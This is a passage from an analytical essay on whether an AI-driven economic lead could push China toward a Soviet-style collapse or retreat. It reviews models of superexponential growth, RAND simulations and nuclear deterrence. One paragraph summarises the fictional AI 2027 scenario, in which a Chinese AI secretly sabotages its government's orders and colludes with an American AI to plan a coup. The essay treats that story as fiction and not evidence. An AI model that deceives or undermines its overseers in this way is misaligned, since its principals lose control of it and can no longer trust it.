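In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that autocracies that began in social revolution tend to last, which would help explain Cuba's endurance. They define a social revolution as a violent overthrow from below in which the old state collapses and the new rulers try to remake society. They find 20 such regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900. Of these 20, 71 per cent lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the other autocracies.

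In their account, radical governments last because they make enemies. The new rulers seize property or try to export their revolution, and their opponents respond with civil war or invasion. Some regimes are destroyed, as the Khmer Rouge were in Cambodia. Those that survive end up with a united elite, a strong and loyal security force, and no independent organisations able to lead an opposition. The Cuban government, for example, expanded its army from 5,000 to 300,000 under the threat of an American-backed invasion. No one in the Communist Party leadership defected during the crisis of the 1990s.

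Levitsky and Way include regimes that fell within months, so they don't study only the survivors. But wars may eliminate weak regimes without strengthening the others, and 20 cases are too few to separate the two effects.

North Korea is not on Levitsky and Way's list. *North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* describes its regime as imposed by the Soviet Union and backed militarily by China. But the Korean War may have had much the same effect as a revolutionary war, and Levitsky and Way accept that other violent conflicts can produce some of the same strengths.

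Levitsky and Way's theory fits the Soviet Union's first seventy years better than its last few. It explains why the regime survived famine, Stalin's purges and the German invasion. The two men explained the collapse differently in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022). Way called it "in many ways a collapse by suicide", because Gorbachev weakened a party that faced no serious opposition. Levitsky thought revolutionary regimes become more ordinary as their founders die and threats recede, and then depend more on economic growth. He cited Mexico, where he thinks the economic crises of the 1980s and 1990s brought down a regime that had begun in revolution.

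On Levitsky's account, outgrowing a rival economically could matter more, because an ageing regime could be vulnerable to economic failure in a way that a young one is not. Levitsky and Way also expect later generations of officers to be less willing to shoot. The hesitation in Moscow in August 1991 is consistent with this, but the crackdown in Baku had come only nineteen months earlier, so Soviet officers had at most partly lost their willingness to use force.

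The theory also does little to explain the union republics' role in the break-up. Yugoslavia, another revolutionary regime with national republics, broke up too. Albania had a revolutionary regime but no such republics, and it stayed intact when communist rule ended.

### The three states compared

| | Soviet Union | North Korea | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap | United States two to three times richer per head in the mid-1980s | South Korea about 5 times richer in 1990 and 29 times in 2024 | United States about 8 times richer in 1990 |
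| Willingness to use force | None in Eastern Europe in 1989; inconsistent at home | Very high | High enough to stop protests in 1994 and 2021, mostly by arrests |
| National republics | Fifteen, with a formal right to secede | None | None |
| Outside patron | None | China, and more recently Russia | Soviet Union, then Venezuela until January 2026 |
| Leader's reforms | Contested elections, a freer press and a weaker Party | Some tolerance of markets | Limited private business; no political opening |
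| Outcome | Party lost power and the state broke up in 1991 | Kim family still rules | Communists still in power in early December 2026, under blockade |

The Soviet Union collapsed despite having the smallest income gap, so a large gap is clearly not enough to end communist rule. The table cannot show which of the other differences preserved it in North Korea and Cuba, because the Soviet Union differed from both in every row. The timing of the Soviet collapse points to Gorbachev's political reforms, because they were new, whereas the republics had existed for decades and the Soviet Union had never had a patron.

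Defenders of the Soviet precedent can fairly reply that North Korea and Cuba are small enough for a friendly country to sustain at little cost. At $70 a barrel, all the oil Cuba needs would cost about $2.6 billion a year, while Gaidar put the Soviet loss from cheap oil at $20 billion a year. Small states also have less to give up. Relative decline undermined the Soviet government's claim to lead half the world, but it could not undermine Havana's more modest aims in the same way.

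Decline may also end a country's ability to compete abroad while its government survives. Cuba once fought wars in Africa, but its last troops left Angola in 1991, under an agreement made before Soviet aid ended. In 1992 Castro said Cuba no longer gave military support to revolutions abroad, and its army shrank to a fraction of its former size. Cuba had retreated from the rivalry, though more because it lost its patron than because of American growth. In early 2024 North Korea also gave up its official goal of reunification with the South, but it now threatens American cities, which it could not do when the two Koreas were equally rich.

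This evidence bears mainly on one of the four outcomes, the end of Party rule, which even an extreme income gap did not bring about in North Korea. It bears less directly on retreat from the rivalry, where Cuba gives the claim some support and North Korea mostly counts against it. Neither country had union republics or allies like those in Eastern Europe to lose, so they cannot show whether a growth lead would make a larger state break up or lose its allies.

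## How large a lead AI could open over a rival

South Korea took 54 years to become 29 times as rich per head as North Korea. Some writers on AI expect a gap that large to open between great powers within a decade or two. A government that fell behind so fast would have much less time to adapt than the Soviet leadership had, so the speed at which the gap opens could matter as much as its size. Both the speed and the size depend mainly on whether the rival can copy and deploy the leading country's AI.

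### Growth that speeds up with size

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how AGI could break this pattern in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country can use its output to buy more machines, but not more people. If AI and robots could do every job, it could also buy more labour, then use the extra output to buy still more. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which economists call superexponential growth.

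Davidson, who describes his conclusions as tentative, uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is a country's starting output and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson gives no value for k. The table uses 0.03, which makes a leader with a starting output of 1 grow at 3 per cent a year at first. The follower starts at 0.65, roughly China's size relative to the United States at market exchange rates.

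| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth, per cent | Follower's output | Follower's growth, per cent | Follower as per cent of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 65 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 4.3 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 57 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 7.5 | 1.07 | 3.2 | 43 |
| 30 | 10.00 | 30.0 | 1.57 | 4.7 | 16 |

The follower falls behind slowly for twenty years and then very quickly. Soon after year 33 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe a period of acceleration before some physical limit takes hold. Davidson thinks a country would have to double its output every couple of years to end up with nearly all the world economy. He finds that plausible because he expects advanced technology could eventually let both AI labour and physical infrastructure double in weeks.

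The follower's output more than doubles over the thirty years, so it falls far behind without getting poorer. The Soviet Union, by contrast, got poorer in its last two years.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. One is that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. If the follower in the example joins partners with a combined output of 0.60, the bloc starts at 1.25, slightly larger than the leader, and is twice the leader's size after twenty years. A country can therefore outgrow the world only if it and its allies start with more than half of world output.

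The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson also thinks America could pass half alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. A quarter share cannot itself rise eightfold, so the increase has to apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. Raising that ratio from one-third to eight-thirds would give America 73 per cent of world output.

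But no country makes everything it needs. An America that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept this, or separate from its rivals gradually, because very fast growth would soon make up the loss. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. This estimate seems optimistic, since it assumes that an economy that had just lost two-thirds of its output would keep doubling.

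Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals can copy the leader, since imitating a technology is easier than discovering it. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computation on an answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and a foreign buyer can take apart a robot or a chip to see how it works.

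American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because AI needs factories, raw materials and people to do physical work, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to direct workers in, say, German factories as they build new kinds of robots, which would then build the next generation in the same places. To stop this, Washington would have to forbid very profitable sales and risk losing the customers to Chinese companies.

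Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Allies might hesitate to join, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared commitment to democracy could prevent this, but an ally that gave up its trade with China would still be taking a risk.

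### How fast the leader might grow

A country could open a large lead over a rival even if its growth rate stayed constant. If the leader grew at 20 per cent a year and its rival at 4 per cent, the rival's economy would fall from 65 to 20 per cent of the size of the leader's in about eight years. By comparison, the CIA estimated that Soviet output fell only from 58 to 55 per cent of American output between 1975 and the early 1980s.

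Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like the faster case. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he considers it plausible that automated labour and robot factories will raise growth to tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' output will "trounce" everyone else's. The arithmetic is sound, since if the leader grew at 20 per cent a year and the rival at 4 per cent, the rival's economy would be 16 per cent of the leader's size after ten years. But he assumes the growth rates rather than deriving them from a model of the economy.

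The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma gets lower figures from such a model. His *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares two futures for the same economy between 2025 and 2045. In one, AI only helps people work. In the other, AI agents replace workers and researchers, and companies can copy the agents at will. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and by 2045 it is three to four times as large.

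A few extreme simulations inflate these averages. A steady lead of 3.8 points would only about double an economy's size relative to its rival's over twenty years, and the median lead of 2.6 points would multiply it by about 1.7. If the leader had agents and its rival had only assistive tools, the rival would fall from 65 per cent of the leader's size to about 39 per cent by 2045 at the median lead. That is a serious decline, but much slower than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

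Many economists expect far less. Sytsma cites a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that works out at 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of extra growth a year over a decade. Even if a rival got none of this benefit, after twenty years at the higher figure its economy would fall only from 65 to 63 per cent of the size of the leader's. Acemoglu did not assume AGI, though, so his estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if companies built it.

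Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. If design takes half the time needed to bring a product to market, AI that makes design instant only doubles the speed of the whole process. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, but also reports that AI specialists are more optimistic. In a 2023 survey, more than half of them saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

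### A rival that follows with a delay

All these calculations assume that the rival grows more slowly. A rival that can copy the leader may grow just as fast but start later. With continuous growth at rate g, a delay of d years multiplies the rival's relative size by e^(−gd). The table assumes growth of 20 per cent a year and a rival that would be 65 per cent of the leader's size without the delay.

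| Delay | Loss of relative size, per cent | Rival as per cent of leader |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 61 |
| 7 months | 11 | 58 |
| 3 years | 45 | 36 |

The rival falls behind by this amount only once, and then stays at the same percentage of the leader's size as long as both countries keep growing at 20 per cent. A delay sets the rival back further when growth is faster, so in Davidson's accelerating world the gap would widen even if the delay stayed constant. At continuous growth of 100 per cent a year, a seven-month delay would reduce the rival's size relative to the leader's by 44 per cent.

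Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch combines many benchmark scores into one index and measures how long Chinese companies take to match a level already reached by an American model.

A lead in AI models does not by itself give a country an economic lead, because a model adds to output only when people use it. Suppose the leader's AI can do 40 per cent of office work, but firms use it for only 10 per cent of that work. The follower's older AI can do 35 per cent of office work, and firms use it for 15 per cent of that. AI then does 4 per cent of the leader's office work and just over 5 per cent of the follower's.

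A country's economy can also be further behind than its benchmark scores suggest, if it has an excellent model but too few chips to run it for everyone who would pay for it. Or the country may be behind in models and chips but ahead in factories and power stations. Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He thought China could catch up by building faster and stealing American algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast that the leaders' output would far exceed everyone else's.

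### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

A later RAND report, by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. It has two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, in the hardware available to run it and, in some versions, in other capital. A gap of zero means that the blocs are level. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations determine the result:

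yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × quality gap + d × deployment gap

The number a is negative if copying erodes the leader's advantage in quality, and d is negative because the follower eventually adopts AI widely too. The number b measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. If both gaps are 1 and a and d are both −0.2, each gap grows by 0.1 a year when b and c are 0.3, and shrinks by 0.1 a year when they are 0.1. When a and d are negative, the two gaps widen each other fast enough for the lead to grow if b times c is greater than a times d.

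Sytsma also allows the parameter *a* to be positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI development. The quality gap then widens even if neither country learns anything from deployment.

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI, which helps the follower at first. But the leader earns more and can spend the money on hardware. If it builds capacity faster than the follower, the shortage eventually protects its lead.

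Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each. He drew most of the inputs at random from wide ranges and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment response | Lead fades, per cent of runs | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
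|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

To become a hundred times richer than the follower in twenty years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. About half of the runs reached a hundredfold lead. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below that level, the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer after twenty years, a smaller advantage than America had over the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War.

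These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a*, the effect of the quality gap on itself, from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the draws. Any positive value makes the lead grow, whatever the other numbers are. It is therefore unsurprising that most leads grew, or that 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps occurred in runs where AI progress reinforced itself. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how far AI might speed up its own development, combined with rough assumptions about how much of the gain the leader could keep to itself.

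The result that does not depend on self-accelerating AI is more modest. In 82 runs, about 2 per cent of the total, the gap reached 100-fold even though copying was eroding the leader's technical advantage. Nearly all of these runs relied on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. They show that dominance is possible without an explosion in AI progress, but not that it is likely.

Sytsma also tested interventions that began once the leader was five times richer. A strong programme to slow the leader's research and access to hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where AI progress did not reinforce itself, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. Acting earlier worked better, which gives a follower that expects self-accelerating AI a reason to interfere before it is sure. That interference might resemble the Chinese cyberattacks and missile strikes in Delaney's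 estimates.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that nobody loses control of it, and that copying doesn't become easier as the gap widens, all of which favour the leader. He acknowledges that if large gaps made catching up easier, leads would grow in fewer cases, and some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead become very large but finite. The two blocs do not trade goods in the model, which also leaves out new alliances and policy changes beyond the interventions he tested. He leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military dominance.

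### Whether a growth lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI would bring military dominance. He predicts that a country with superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines, sabotage missiles with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy could launch. If he is right, the leading country could disarm its rival without waiting for it to collapse.

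James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, disagrees in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy one another's cities after AGI. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to work at the first attempt, against an opponent that could use decoys and move its weapons at random. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Because nobody could test the strike in real conditions, even a very capable AI could not reliably calculate the odds.

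Fearon thinks missile defence has a similar problem, because missiles are only one way to deliver a warhead. A country that feared an American shield could smuggle small bombs into American cities or send them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences.

Fearon applies this argument to economic growth. Even if AGI made a country enormously richer, that country would not be able to take territory from a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The poorer country can win the auction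 if it cares more about what is at stake.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident. Fearon doubts the value of defining a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, but Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They add that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to launch in a crisis. Fearon accepts that a country's efforts to protect its arsenal could create new dangers.

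Fearon has the stronger case on any attack that AI developers can currently describe, because the defender can respond to each one and needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack. His case is weaker on technology that nobody has thought of yet. His argument and Goldstein and Salib's are both about conquest, and they leave open whether a nuclear state might give up the competition or fall apart from within.

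### What could turn a gap into an outcome

A growth lead could bankrupt a rival that insisted on matching the leader's armed forces. If the leader in Davidson's example spent 5 per cent of its output on defence, the follower would have to spend about 8 per cent at the start, 12 per cent at year 20 and 32 per cent at year 30. The Soviet Union spent a percentage in the low or middle teens for decades, so only the 32 per cent figure goes far beyond its experience. A rival that wanted only to keep a secure arsenal could spend much less.

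A country that matches the leader's investment in AI can earn the money back. If data centres that cost 100 add 25 a year to output for six years, the country gets back 150. A missile shield adds nothing that anyone can sell, so the Strategic Defense Initiative threatened the Soviet Union with pure expense. An AI race might instead make both countries richer.

The investment could still become a drain. If export controls doubled the price of the same computing power, the follower would spend 200 to get 150 back. The state might also build data centres that nobody needs, as Soviet planners did with steelworks, or use its best chips for weapons. Sytsma considers annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 per cent of output. The follower could bear to waste the whole sum at the bottom of that range, but at the top the spending would take nearly as large a share of output as the Soviet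 armed forces did.

Retreat from the rivalry seems more likely than bankruptcy. A government that saw its country's relative size fall by two-thirds in eight years might decide that foreign bases and client states were no longer worth the money, as Soviet leaders did after a much smaller decline. The leading country could encourage a retreat by offering access to advanced AI, as Amodei proposes. But that access would also help the rival grow, so the leading country would give up part of its lead in exchange for the retreat.

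A rapidly widening gap might also push a government into reforms it could not control. Eight years is only slightly longer than Gorbachev was in power, whereas Soviet growth had been slowing for some twenty years before he took office. Replacing millions of workers with AI would be politically dangerous in any country, but it would also raise output, giving the government money to compensate them. Gorbachev's reforms, by contrast, raised wages while the shops emptied. The country leading in AI would face the same upheaval before its rival did.

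It is harder to say whether the follower's citizens would stop believing in their system. In Davidson's example, the follower's output grows faster every year. Its citizens might resent the leader's greater wealth, but they would have less reason to than Soviet citizens, whose living standards were barely rising. And if AI services are cheap and easy to copy, the gap between the two countries might be less visible in daily life than in the national accounts.

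The lead might also cause no upheaval inside the rival country, which could keep its arsenal, buy or copy what it needed and accept second place. AI might even make its government more secure. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could watch everyone and command robotic police programmed to obey, which would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. Simpler AI would provide some of the same protection, since a government does not need the world's best model to censor its citizens. Machines might also carry out orders that people would hesitate to follow. The Soviet plotters failed in August 1991 partly because their officers hesitated to attack a crowd.

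*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings, one of which includes regime change in China. In that ending, called "slowdown", the United States pauses to make its AI safe, keeps its lead and signs a treaty with China. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread across China, and when the Communist Party tries to suppress them, its own AI sabotages the effort. A bloodless coup follows, then elections, under a plan the American and Chinese AIs have been working on together for years.

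The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that anything like this will happen. It also isn't about outgrowing a rival. In the story, the Party falls because it has handed its means of repression to an AI that was never loyal to it, not because Americans have become richer or China has spent too much trying to keep up. A government whose economy matched America's could fall the same way.

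## Whether China could go the way of the Soviet Union

*Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* calls the Soviet and Chinese systems "far more alike than not". Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They point out that Soviet output reached 57 per cent of America's in the 1970s, by the CIA's estimate, and that Chinese output is now about 65 per cent.

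The two percentages are not comparable, however. The CIA averaged Soviet and American prices, while the Chinese figure converts yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate, which understates the output of a country with low prices. The World Bank's price-adjusted measure, which is closest to the CIA's, puts China's output about 30 per cent above America's, whereas the CIA put Soviet output at little more than half of America's.

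### The two countries side by side

In the table, the Chinese figures for growth, nationality and age are official. The estimate of China's defence burden comes from SIPRI, and the debt total from the Bank for International Settlements. Most figures are rounded.

| | Soviet Union, around 1985 | China, 2025 or latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Output relative to the United States | 55 per cent | 65 per cent at exchange rates; about 130 per cent adjusted for prices |
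| Growth | 1.8 per cent a year (CIA); 0.6 per cent (Khanin) | 5 per cent |
| Defence burden | Low or middle teens, per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Share of world goods exports | 4 to 5 per cent | 14 to 15 per cent |
| Largest nationality | Russians, 52 per cent | Han Chinese, 91 per cent |
| Right of secession | Fifteen union republics | None |
| Energy | Fuel made up about half of exports | Imports over 70 per cent of its crude oil |
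| Debt | About $30 billion owed abroad; budget deficit of 2.4 per cent of output | Total debt about three times output, mostly owed at home |
| People aged 65 or over | Under 10 per cent | About 16 per cent |

China is much less likely to break up than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet state lost nearly half its population when the republics left. China's two most restive regions, Xinjiang and Tibet, cover about 30 per cent of its land but hold only about 2 per cent of its people. Both are "autonomous regions" that the constitution calls inalienable parts of China, so their legal position is closer to Chechnya's than to Ukraine's.

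China also has no bloc of satellite states like the one the Soviet Union had in Eastern Europe to lose. Its only formal treaty ally is North Korea, and no foreign government relies on Chinese troops to stay in power.

Whether China would retreat from the rivalry depends most on its defence burden. The CIA once underestimated the Soviet burden by half. Even if SIPRI has made the same mistake about China, the true figure would be 3.4 per cent of output, about the same as America's. To match American military spending, China would have to spend about 5 per cent of its output on defence, or 17 per cent if its economy shrank to a fifth of the size of America's. America would have to outgrow China by an enormous margin before China faced the burden that the Soviet Union carried for decades.

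A fall in the oil price, which cost the Soviet Union so much export revenue, would save China money because it imports oil. But China depends on foreign customers and on tankers that a hostile navy could stop, so the United States has ways to hurt China that it never had against the Soviet Union. Using them would also hurt American companies and allies.

Growth, debt and ageing bear mainly on the end of Party rule, where China looks more vulnerable.

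### Tiananmen, 1989

The Chinese Communist Party nearly lost control in 1989, two years before the Soviet party lost it. That April, students gathered in Beijing's Tiananmen Square to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader the Party had removed. They called for a freer press and an end to official corruption, and inflation of about 18 per cent led many other city residents to support them. When Gorbachev arrived for a summit in May, protesters filled the square, and some of them admired him.

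The Party leader, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law. Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the commission in charge of the armed forces, overruled him. Troops set out for the centre of Beijing on 20 May, but crowds blocked the roads and the soldiers turned back. Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead his troops into the city and later went to prison.

So far this was much like Moscow in August 1991, with a divided leadership, a crowd and at least one general who would not attack. But Deng had the authority to try again. He brought in units from across the country, and on the night of 3 June they shot their way into the city. The government admitted to about 300 deaths, including soldiers, while other estimates range from several hundred to more than 2,000. On 4 June, as the army finished clearing the square, Poland held the election that ended Communist rule there.

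Two differences seem more important than relative wealth in explaining why Chinese troops fired on protesters in 1989 and Soviet troops held back in 1991. Deng and the other elders had fought in the revolution, which fits Levitsky and Way's argument about founding generations. Deng also had two weeks to find troops who would obey him, whereas the Moscow plotters gave up after three days. Relative wealth can't explain the difference, because China was far poorer than the Soviet Union. China hadn't been falling behind either, since its economy had grown quickly for a decade.

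### What the Party learned from 1991

According to *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party*, the Party came out of 1989 with a list of four threats to its rule: economic stagnation, social and economic discontent, ideological subversion, and political pluralism. It then spent years studying how the Soviet party fell.

The political scientist David Shambaugh examined these post-mortems for a book published in 2008. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he found that Chinese analysts traced the trouble much further back than Western ones did, concluding that the Soviet party had been decaying since Stalin's time. They thought Gorbachev was right that reform was necessary but wrong to reform politics and the economy at the same time.

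The Diplomat's *What China Learned From the Soviet Union's Fall* (2012) divides Chinese views of the collapse into those that blamed Gorbachev, the Soviet system or the West. Conservatives preferred to blame Gorbachev. Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, called him a traitor to socialism in 2004.

In December 2012, within weeks of becoming Party leader, Xi told officials in Guangdong that the Soviet party had collapsed partly because its members' ideals had wavered. He said it had proportionally more members than the Chinese party, but "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist". The journalist Gao (2013) published extracts from the speech in *Beijing Observation*, and The Tech's *Vowing reform, China’s leader airs other message in private* (2013) reports that three insiders confirmed them. The Diplomat's *China's Soviet Lessons* (2013) rejects the conclusion that Xi was a hardliner posing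 as a reformer. In the same speech, Xi defended economic reform but insisted that some things would never change, however long China waited.

Xi also said that the Soviet army stood aside because reformers had separated it from the Party, which left the coup's leaders without the means to use power. This is a poor account of August 1991, because the plotters had tanks in Moscow but could not count on their officers. Tighter Party control might have produced more obedient officers, though the Soviet party had kept political officers in the army for seventy years.

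In April 2013 the Party's General Office circulated a secret notice, now known as Document No. 9. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained it, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) gives a full translation, which its editors consider authentic. The notice warns officials against seven ideas:

- Western constitutional democracy, including armies that answer to the state instead of the Party
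- "universal values"
- civil society
- neoliberal economics, which it blames for disaster in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe
- Western ideas of journalism
- "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the Party's past
- doubts about whether China's reforms are still socialist

Document 9 tells officials to keep control of the media and give "incorrect thinking" no outlet. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later*, an essay by a former State Department analyst, says the document shows a loathing, or perhaps a fear, of anything Western.

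Chinese research on the Soviet collapse has narrowed. In *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* by Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov recalls that Chinese scholars in the 1990s examined economic performance, ethnic mobilisation and the strain of military spending. A single explanation, ideological decay, has since largely replaced research on these causes. He thinks this shift reflects the Party's present anxieties, not better scholarship. The earlier work was closer to the truth, so Xi's party may be guarding against an oversimplified version of the 1991 collapse.

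Xi's emphasis has since shifted. In January 2021 he said the Soviet party had become a privileged group that protected only its own interests. Neil Thomas, another contributor to the collection, links this to the "common prosperity" campaign against inequality that Xi promoted later that year.

These lessons changed how the Party governs. A 2018 law bans defaming revolutionary heroes, which makes it harder for Chinese newspapers to reopen the crimes of the past, as Soviet newspapers did at the start of glasnost. Party investigators have recently punished more than 600,000 people a year, mostly for corruption. If Solnick's comparison with a bank run is right, punishing the first officials who steal could prevent a similar run in China.

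Xi has been hardest on the army. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. The purges make it harder for generals to conspire, but they suggest that Xi still doubts the loyalty of men he promoted himself.

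### Where China is weak

China's official growth rate of 5 per cent may be far too high. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, has put recent growth at roughly half that. At 2.5 per cent, China would no longer be gaining much on the United States.

The worst trouble is in property, which, with related industries, once made up about a quarter of the economy. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted in 2021, and investment in property fell by about 17 per cent in 2025 alone. Families who had put most of their savings into flats became poorer. Local governments lost much of their income from selling land and still have to service heavy debts.

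China's population has fallen every year since 2022 and its workforce is shrinking, but it still invests about 40 per cent of its output, a larger share than the Soviet Union did. That combination hurt Soviet industry. But Chinese firms have stronger reasons than Soviet firms had to install machines that save labour, because they pay market prices for labour and most can go bankrupt.

These problems would not necessarily produce a Soviet-style breakdown. By 1990 Soviet citizens had more money than there were goods to buy, whereas Chinese factories make more than Chinese consumers want to buy. The Chinese government can therefore give its citizens more money without emptying the shops. It also owns the largest banks, which makes a sudden financial collapse less likely than years of slow growth.

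A slow decline would still matter to a party that has offered its people prosperity in place of political rights. Document No. 9 concedes that economic failure can cause major disorder. But if China did stagnate, American economic growth would not be the cause. Beijing set off the property crisis itself when it limited developers' borrowing in 2020, after encouraging construction for years.

Succession could be more dangerous. Xi is 73, abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and has no obvious heir. Kennan considered the transfer of power a weak point of the Soviet system, and the Politburo did not foresee what Gorbachev would do. Although Xi can purge people who disagree with him, he can't know what an ambitious subordinate will do after he is gone.

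### The argument for seeking victory

Pottinger and Gallagher set out their strategy in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. The opening, reproduced in Hudson Institute's *No Substitute for Victory*, accuses the Biden administration of sacrificing long-term victory for a brief thaw. In a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, they say winning would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people felt free to explore other forms of government. The first outcome, a retreat from the rivalry, does not require the second, which is something close to the end of Party rule. In the Soviet case, the retreat came first.

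Pottinger and Gallagher take their reasoning from Richard Pipes, who drafted Reagan's 1983 directive. Pipes believed that the Soviet regime would be less aggressive when it was failing and worried at home, and more aggressive when it felt secure. Pottinger and Gallagher conclude that Washington should not help China out of its economic difficulties. They deny that this amounts to regime change and say they would let Communism "subvert itself".

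*What Does America Want From China?*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, collects published replies criticizing the plan. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, calls it a bad bet on a great power's collapse. He expects that Chinese leaders would see little reason for restraint if they were convinced that America wanted total victory, and that American allies would refuse to join in. He adds that the end of Communist rule in Russia eventually led to Vladimir Putin. Paul Heer, a former intelligence officer, thinks that Pottinger and Gallagher exaggerate China's aims.

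Weiss and Steinberg, in *The Perils of Estrangement*, argue that American pressure is as likely to strengthen an authoritarian government as to weaken it. They ask why nuclear-armed leaders would give up power without a fight. Responsible Statecraft's *House China hawk lights a match on his way out the door* complains that the original article never adequately explains what winning would mean. The columnist Fareed Zakaria argued that containing China was too hard. Pottinger and Gallagher replied in *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024) that he had not considered the harm of failing to try.

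Pipes's rule has a mixed record. Gorbachev's retreat fits it, but Brezhnev sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979, when Soviet growth was already slowing, and both Andropov and North Korea's Kims responded to decline with defiance. Weakness limits what a government can do, but its leaders still decide whether to conciliate or frighten its enemies.

Doshi argues more convincingly that declaring an aim is dangerous than that pressure is hopeless. Pottinger and Gallagher fairly reply that the Party felt threatened even while the United States was helping China to grow, as Doshi wrote in an earlier book, so American reassurance does not reliably calm Beijing either.

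### AI and the Party's grip

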